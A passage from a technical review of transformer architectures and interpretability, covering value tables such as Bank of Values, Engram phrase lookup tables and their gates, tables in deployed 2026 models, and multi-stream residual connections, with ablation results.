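MLPs in pretrained models also store much information that isn't token-level. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) continued training Pythia-160M on text that contained a repeated passage. With the attention weights frozen, the model still memorised about 40 tokens of the passage, 80% as many as when all weights could change. The paper concludes that memorisation requires changes to the MLPs, though the MLPs in this model have twice as many weights as attention. The MLPs need contextual input to reproduce a passage, because each next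 token depends on the preceding text. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes that attention heads carry information about which sequence the model is processing, and that MLPs use it to retrieve the stored continuation.

Pretrained models differ most clearly from the toy models when researchers remove the weights that hold frequent associations. In Chen and colleagues' two-layer model, this left an almost perfect contextual predictor, because those weights are in the second MLP, which comes after all the attention layers, so no head depends on its output. When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram weights from pretrained models, the generated text became repetitions of a single common token, while removing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. Later layers in these models use the first MLP's output, so contextual computation depends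 on the same weights that supply the bigrams.

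## Models built with separate token lookup tables

Removing a component from a trained model shows what that model learned to depend on. Researchers can instead apply the lookup-table test of "token-level" before training, by giving a component only the identity of a token as input. The rest of the model can then adapt to that component.

### Value vectors without context

He and colleagues applied this test to value vectors, which attention heads copy from one position to another. An ordinary head computes the value at "bank" from the residual stream, so in a late layer the value can include information that earlier heads copied from "steep". In a 12-layer, 135-million-parameter model, they tried two substitutes that depend only on the token. One reuses the first layer's values, which the model computes before any attention. The other multiplies the token's embedding by the later layer's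 own value matrix. The loss is in bits per byte of held-out text, and lower is better.

| Source of the values | Layers changed | Scale | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (standard) | None | None | 0.854 |
| First layer's values | All 12 | Fixed | 0.872 |
| First layer's values | Last 4 | Fixed | 0.849 |
| Embedding | Last 4 | Fixed | 0.847 |
| Embedding | Last 4 | Learned | 0.845 |
| Embedding and residual stream | Last 4 | Learned | 0.845 |

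Token-only values harm the model when every layer uses them, but not when only the last third of layers does. Adding contextual values back to those layers brings no further improvement. When the weights on the two sources were learned, training gave the token-only values much larger weights and pushed the weights on the contextual values towards zero in several layers.

Some of these gaps are too small to interpret, since differences of a few thousandths may be noise or a side effect of optimisation. For example, adding a learned scale to the standard values raised the loss from 0.854 to 0.858, although the model could have left the scale at 1.

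If the value depends only on the token, the model doesn't have to compute it at all. Bank of Values, the design that He and colleagues proposed in June 2026, gives each of the last third of layers a table $E$ with one learned row per vocabulary entry. The value at position $j$ is then

$$v_j = \gamma\, E[t_j]$$

with one learned scale $\gamma$ per layer. During text generation, these layers no longer have to keep the values of earlier tokens in memory, which saves space once the text is longer than the vocabulary (32,768 tokens here).

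They also trained 24-layer models with 780 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens. The benchmark score is an average over 21 tests, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.

| Values | Layers changed | Loss | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (standard) | None | 0.722 | 0.260 |
| First layer's values | All 24 | 0.741 | 0.210 |
| First layer's values | Last 8 | 0.718 | 0.242 |
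| Embedding | Last 8 | 0.719 | 0.259 |
| Table | Last 8 | 0.714 | 0.272 |
| Table and residual stream | Every second | 0.712 | 0.268 |

After training on 100 billion tokens, the model with tables still outperformed the standard one, with a loss of 0.663 against 0.671. Its benchmark score was 0.351 against 0.334, and it did better on 16 of the 21 tests. Results on single tests are unreliable, though. For example, accuracy on a set of law-school logic questions was 2.6 points higher with tables in the shorter training run but 11.3 points lower in the longer one.

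The comparison holds computation roughly constant, but not the number of parameters. Eight tables of 32,768 rows and 1,536 columns add about 400 million parameters, half as many as the entire standard model has. The embedding variant removes context from the same eight layers without adding parameters, and it only matches the standard model on the benchmarks. He and colleagues consider the two variants equally expressive and suggest that the tables perform better partly because they need less computation per token, which allows more training data. But a table can hold any vector for any token, while the embedding variant has to produce all 32,768 values with a single 1,536 × 1,536 matrix. The safer conclusion is that context can be removed from the values in late layers without hurting benchmark results, and that the improvement may come largely from the added parameters.

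### What attention moves and where it looks

Only the values lose their context. The queries and keys in the same layers still come from the residual stream, and so does the input to the MLPs. A head in one of the last layers adds

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O\, \gamma E[t_j]$$

where the weights $A_{ij}$ can depend on the entire text so far. At "was", the head can use everything the model knows about the passage to decide whether to attend to "steep" or "bank". But the vector it gets from "bank" is the same whichever kind of bank is meant. If the head needs the riverbank sense, it has to attend to "steep" as well, or rely on what earlier layers already brought to "was".

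In the path expansion, the last layers lose V-composition, where one head passes on what another has gathered, but keep Q- and K-composition. The 12-layer model has six heads per layer, so without its MLPs it would have $7^{12}$, or about 14 billion, paths. Tables in the last four layers reduce the total to $7^8 + 24$, or about 5.8 million, because each of the 24 heads there adds only one path.

This may explain why the restriction hurts when it applies to every layer. An early MLP joins "sap" and "iens" at the second token. If every head could copy only raw tokens, later positions would receive only the pieces and would have to join them again. He and colleagues leave the reason for the depth effect open, but the effect fits the layer-skipping experiments by Csordás and colleagues, in which the upper half of a model produced few intermediate results that later tokens used.

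### Value residual learning

The idea of giving late layers token-only values is older. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, mixed the first layer's values $V_1$ into those of every later layer $n$:

$$V_n' = \lambda_1 V_1 + \lambda_2 V_n$$

The resulting models matched the loss of ordinary ones with 16% fewer parameters or 20% less training data. Zhou and colleagues argue that layers dilute token information as they add to the ordinary residual stream, and that an extra connection restores this information.

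They also added first-layer versions of other parts of attention in an 8-layer model, which separates the information attention moves from the positions it attends to. These losses are on a different scale from those above.

| First-layer part added to later layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.739 |
| Values | 2.712 |
| Queries | 2.742 |
| Keys | 2.746 |
| Attention weights | 2.757 |

Only the values benefited. Adding the embedding to the stream itself, with equal weight, raised the loss to 2.781, perhaps because it changes the queries and keys too. A connection from the second layer's values barely changed the loss (2.738). Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the ordinary stream already carries that information forward well enough. Another possible explanation is that one round of attention has already taken place by then.

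The last layers gained most. Zhou and colleagues tested a variant that uses only first-layer values in layers 6 to 8 of 8, and its loss was 2.696, well below the ordinary model's. This contradicts the statement by He and colleagues that earlier work replaced contextual values entirely only when it did so in all layers. Sharing the first layer's values across all layers raised the loss to 2.774. With texts of 64,000 tokens instead of 2,048, the fully shared version had a slightly lower loss than ordinary attention (2.749 against 2.753), although ordinary attention tends to overtake it as training continues.

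### Engram and tables for short phrases

A table with one row per token uses the same row for "bank" in "steep bank" and "closed bank". *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram, which uses the last two and the last three tokens as keys. A separate row for every possible pair would take billions of rows, so a hash function maps each phrase to one of a limited number of rows. Because unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, Engram uses eight hash functions for each phrase length, and two phrases rarely share a row in all eight.

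The module joins the retrieved rows into one vector $e_t$. Because that vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, a gate between 0 and 1 controls how much of it enters the stream:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t) \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $h_t$ is the residual stream at that position and $d$ is its dimension. The module adds $\alpha_t W_V e_t$ to the stream. If "bank" appears in an unusual context, $h_t$ may point away from $W_K e_t$, which makes $\alpha_t$ small, so the module adds little. The whole text can therefore affect how much of the stored content the model uses, even though the content itself depends only on local context.

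In the original design, a short convolution also mixes in retrieved vectors from three, six and nine positions back. With three-token keys, information can therefore travel up to 11 positions without passing through an attention head. Because attention isn't the only component that moves information between positions in these models, blocking attention between two nearby tokens isn't enough to separate them.

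#### How much to store and where

Cheng and colleagues added Engram to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token goes through only a few of many MLPs, called experts. They held the total number of parameters and the number active per token constant, and varied how the inactive ones were divided between experts and tables. The loss was lowest with 20–25% of the inactive parameters in tables. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 to about 1.7109. Giving the tables too large a share raised the loss again, because a table can't replace computation that depends on the context.

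*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, also found that, at a fixed total size, loss was lowest with about a quarter of the parameters in tables, but benchmark scores were not clearly better than with experts alone. When the team made the tables larger without removing experts, the loss kept falling while many benchmark scores levelled off.

A single Engram module in a 12-layer model worked best at layer 2, where the loss was 1.770, compared with 1.808 for the model without tables. Cheng and colleagues explain this as a compromise. An earlier lookup saves later layers more of the work of joining tokens into names and phrases, but before the first round of attention, $h_t$ contains only the token, so the gate can't use context. Splitting the same storage between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

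The Qwen team's tests don't support a special role for early layers. Adding a table at layer 1, 2 or 25 lowered the loss from 1.585 to 1.541 in each case. Layer 2 had the best benchmark average, but only by about half a point over layer 25. The team chose layer 2 mainly because the computer can fetch the table's rows from slower memory while layer 1 is running. If a lookup in layer 25 helps as much as one in layer 2, reducing the work of early layers can't be the main reason it helps, at least in that model.

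#### Whether the tables save depth

The argument that lookup tables save work is based on a comparison of two models with 27 billion parameters, one with tables and one with more experts instead. Logit-lens predictions from early layers were closer to the final output in the model with tables. Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have similar patterns of distances. For each layer of the model with tables, they averaged the positions of the five most similar layers in the other model. Layer 5 of the model with tables corresponded to about layer 12 of the other model.

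They connect this to the "Princess of Wales" example, in which a model takes several layers to identify a name. If a table supplies the name in layer 2, later layers could compute something else.

However, the CKA comparison used only the last tokens of named entities, where a phrase table helps most, so its result may not apply to ordinary words. It also shows only that the vectors become similar sooner. That would happen if the table simply wrote the entity's identity into the stream, whether or not later layers did anything useful as a result. The benchmark results are better evidence that they did. The model with tables gained 5.0 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and only 1.9 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. When Cheng and colleagues compared versions with equal loss before long-text training, accuracy at finding several facts hidden in a long text was 97.0% with tables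 and 84.2% without. They attribute this to attention heads no longer having to process local phrases, which is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

#### Removing the tables after training

Cheng and colleagues then switched off the tables in a trained model. The model kept 29% of its score on TriviaQA, but 93% on C3, a reading test where the passage contains the information needed. They conclude that the tables are the main store of factual knowledge, and that the model relies on attention to answer questions about a given text.

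They caution that the model never ran without its tables during training, so removing them can cause errors unrelated to the missing knowledge. They therefore concentrate on the two kinds of task with the clearest results. The tasks also differ in that C3 is multiple-choice, so even guessing would keep part of the score.

The 27-billion-parameter model with tables scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, so keeping 29% of that score after the tables are removed would leave about 15%. The model trained without tables scored 48.8%, so a model can evidently store most of these facts in its other weights. The removal test shows where a model stores facts when it has tables, but it doesn't show what the tables are needed for.

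### Tables in deployed models

Two large models released in 2026 contain tables of this kind. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has them in layers 2 and 15, with keys of two to four tokens, and they take up 40% of its stored size. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one set in layer 2, with keys of two or three tokens. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row to zero and measured accuracy on four sets of questions.

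| Test | DeepSeek | Without tables | Qwen | Without tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (rare entities) | 52.4% | 15.6% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.7% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 89.5% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the tables lowers the PopQA score of DeepSeek's model by 36.8 points. Its answers on that benchmark are still well formed, but the facts are wrong. The model keeps 83% of its TriviaQA score, compared with 29% in the original Engram experiment. Perhaps when a model is trained on much more text, the tables store the rare facts and the rest of the model stores the common ones. The training–inference mismatch applies here too, so the lost points don't directly measure stored knowledge.

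A fact that a table supplies may still count as contextual. For the question about Honus Wagner's sport, a row for "Honus Wagner" could contain "baseball" directly, so attention would not need to bring "Honus" to "Wagner" first. At "Wagner", this information still comes from local context, because the lookup also uses the preceding word.

#### When the gates open

Chen and colleagues recorded gate values in DeepSeek's model to find out when it uses the retrieved vectors. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a corpus of 115 million tokens, the two-token rows for "The" appeared about half a million times and those for the title at most 15 times.

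Gates were smaller for more frequent rows in every measured combination of layer, phrase length and kind of text, although the correlation ranged from −0.63 to almost zero. On PopQA, rows that came up more than 1,000 times in the corpus accounted for 32% of the two-token lookups in layer 2. Their share fell to 3.8% when each lookup was weighted by its squared gates and the size of the vector it added. Common phrases are probably easy for the rest of the model to learn, so the table has little to add.

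The figures in Cheng and colleagues suggest something different, with large gates on stock phrases like "By the way" as well as on names. But their model has eight gates at each position, and the figures show those that best match recognisable patterns, so the correlations are more representative. The correlations may not hold in every model. Chen and colleagues cite a small one, trained on 82 million tokens, in which gates were larger on frequent phrases, though less so as training went on.

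Context also affects the gates. For "a good" in layer 15, the squared gates were 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason", the two extremes for that phrase. For rows with at least 20 lookups in a set of English reading passages, the 90th-percentile value was typically 4.3 times the 10th-percentile value in layer 15 and 2.0 times in layer 2.

Those passages also give a rough measure of how much the phrase alone determines the gate. Among rows with at least five lookups, row identity explained 92% of the gate's variance (on a logarithmic scale) in layer 2 and 71% in layer 15. Small groups inflate these percentages somewhat, but the difference between layers is what one would expect if the deeper stream contained more context.

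#### Names for tables and their keys

Papers also use the term "per-layer embeddings" for tables that feed an inner layer. Chen and colleagues apply it even to Qwen's tables, which are keyed by phrases, although the term suggests one row per token, as in Bank of Values. Whether a table's output can be treated as token-level therefore depends on its keys.

*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tokens in the lookup key with short binary codes, which it computes at each position by checking which learned projections of the residual stream are positive. It then looks up sequences of two or three codes. The module sits in layers 2 and 12, after attention has brought in information from other tokens, so "bank" can get different codes in different sentences. In models with 2 billion parameters, Lngram scored 0.6 points higher than Engram on average over five benchmarks. The lookup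 table is fixed in the same sense that an MLP is a fixed function, and neither is token-level if its input includes information from other tokens.

### Several residual streams

Engram and both deployed models also change the residual stream itself. Instead of one vector per position, they keep four, usually called streams or branches. Hyper-connections are the general form of this design. With the streams as the rows of a matrix $R$, a component reads a weighted sum of them, computes its output $y$, and writes it back:

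$$x = m^\top R, \qquad R' = H R + w\, y^\top$$

The vectors $m$ and $w$ hold one weight per stream for reading and writing, and $H$ mixes the streams with each other. In an ordinary transformer there is one stream and all three are 1, so whatever a component writes stays in the sum unchanged. With hyper-connections, every later layer multiplies it by another mixing matrix. After $L$ components,

$$R^L = H^L \cdots H^1 R^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} H^L \cdots H^{\ell+1}\, w^\ell (y^\ell)^\top$$

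This is still a sum with one term for the embedding and one for each component. But the mixing weights usually depend on the input, so one has to record them in a normal run and freeze them, as with attention patterns. They give context another way to affect token-level terms, because the surrounding text can change how much of the embedding reaches a given stream.

Mixing happens within one position, so it doesn't carry information between tokens. It also combines whole vectors without changing their directions. The virtual weights between two components, $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$, are therefore only multiplied by a scalar that depends on the path through the streams.

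The constrained version in DeepSeek's model preserves more. There, the entries of each row and each column of $H$ add up to 1 and none is negative. Suppose $H$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

in every layer and a component writes a vector into the first of two streams. After five more layers, 66% of it is in the first stream and 34% in the second, but the total is unchanged. Adding up all the streams therefore gives back an ordinary residual sum:

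$$\sum_i R_i' = \sum_i R_i + \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\, y$$

If the model's output uses this total, direct logit attribution works as before, except that each component's contribution is multiplied by a single factor. Components still read the streams with unequal weights, so attribution between components needs the full mixing matrices.

DenseFormer makes a simpler change to the sum. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) describes each layer as receiving a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with 300 extra weights in a 24-layer model. These weights don't depend on the input, so nothing has to be frozen beyond what an ordinary model requires.

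#### What can be traced through the streams

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next leaves out the mixing matrix, so each stream is a plain running total of what the components have written to it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* freezes normalisation and gates, then uses these totals to trace what each component reads. In a 20-layer test model, one of the four streams kept information from the first layer much longer than the others did. The first layer's token-mixing output supplied 13.8% of what attention read in layer 15, compared with 2.0% in a similar model with one stream.

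The measurement compares contributions by length, although they can cancel each other out. It counts only what earlier components wrote, leaving out the embedding that also starts each stream, so the percentages don't show how much of the input is token-level. The preserved output isn't token-level either, because it comes from a recurrent layer that has already combined several tokens.

Qwen's gates scale each coordinate of a stream separately, so rotating the stream and all the matrices around it would change the model. Single coordinates may therefore have a meaning that they lack in an ordinary transformer.

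Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four mixed streams. After freezing the mixing matrices, they set two streams to zero at one layer and then restored one of them. Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 undid at least three quarters of the damage from removing both, so the two hold much of the same information. Other pairs were less equal. With streams 0 and 1 removed, restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 59%.

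Removing a single stream can thus look harmless because another stream holds a copy, much as later heads can compensate for a missing head. The model was weak, passing the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so Peng and colleagues measured changes in the whole distribution of predictions instead of correct answers. It is not yet known how larger models divide facts or word senses among their streams.

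### What carries over to ordinary models

Training a model to work without contextual values doesn't show whether an ordinary model uses them. In Bank of Values, the heads in the last third of the layers can't copy "baseball" from "Wagner", because their value for "Wagner" is the same whether the name refers to the composer or the baseball player. Yet after training on 100 billion tokens, the model with tables did slightly better on factual quiz questions than the standard one (25.4% against 21.9%). It must have learned to fetch such facts in earlier layers or in some other way.

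Swapping experiments by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that ordinary models may often retrieve simple facts early too. One could test an ordinary model directly by replacing its late-layer values with the average value for each token, without retraining, because retraining can obscure what the model depends on, as it did when Oh and colleagues hid the prompt from the top layers.

It is also unclear whether these results hold for larger models. Bank of Values reports results only up to 780 million parameters. The paper that describes DenseFormer retested a range of proposed changes to the transformer, including value residuals, and concluded that most don't carry over to models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. However, Zhou and colleagues found a consistent benefit from value residuals at 1.6 billion parameters.

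In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for something like a phrase table in models never trained with one. They averaged the embeddings of the last few tokens and compared the result with the residual stream of Qwen3-8B. At the two layers they chose for their method, the cosine similarity was 0.31 and 0.14. Shuffling the positions reduced it to 0.17 and 0.08, and random tokens gave about 0.01. Since each average includes the current token, whose embedding is also part of the stream, some of this similarity would occur even if the model ignored the earlier ones. An average that left out the current token would be a better test.

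They also added these averages, scaled by the similarity, to the streams of six Qwen and Llama models without any training. This raised every model's mean score over ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points, but the gain on PopQA was at most 0.3 points. Averages of existing embeddings may make local wording easier for later layers to use, but they don't supply the facts about rare names that DeepSeek's model keeps in its trained tables.
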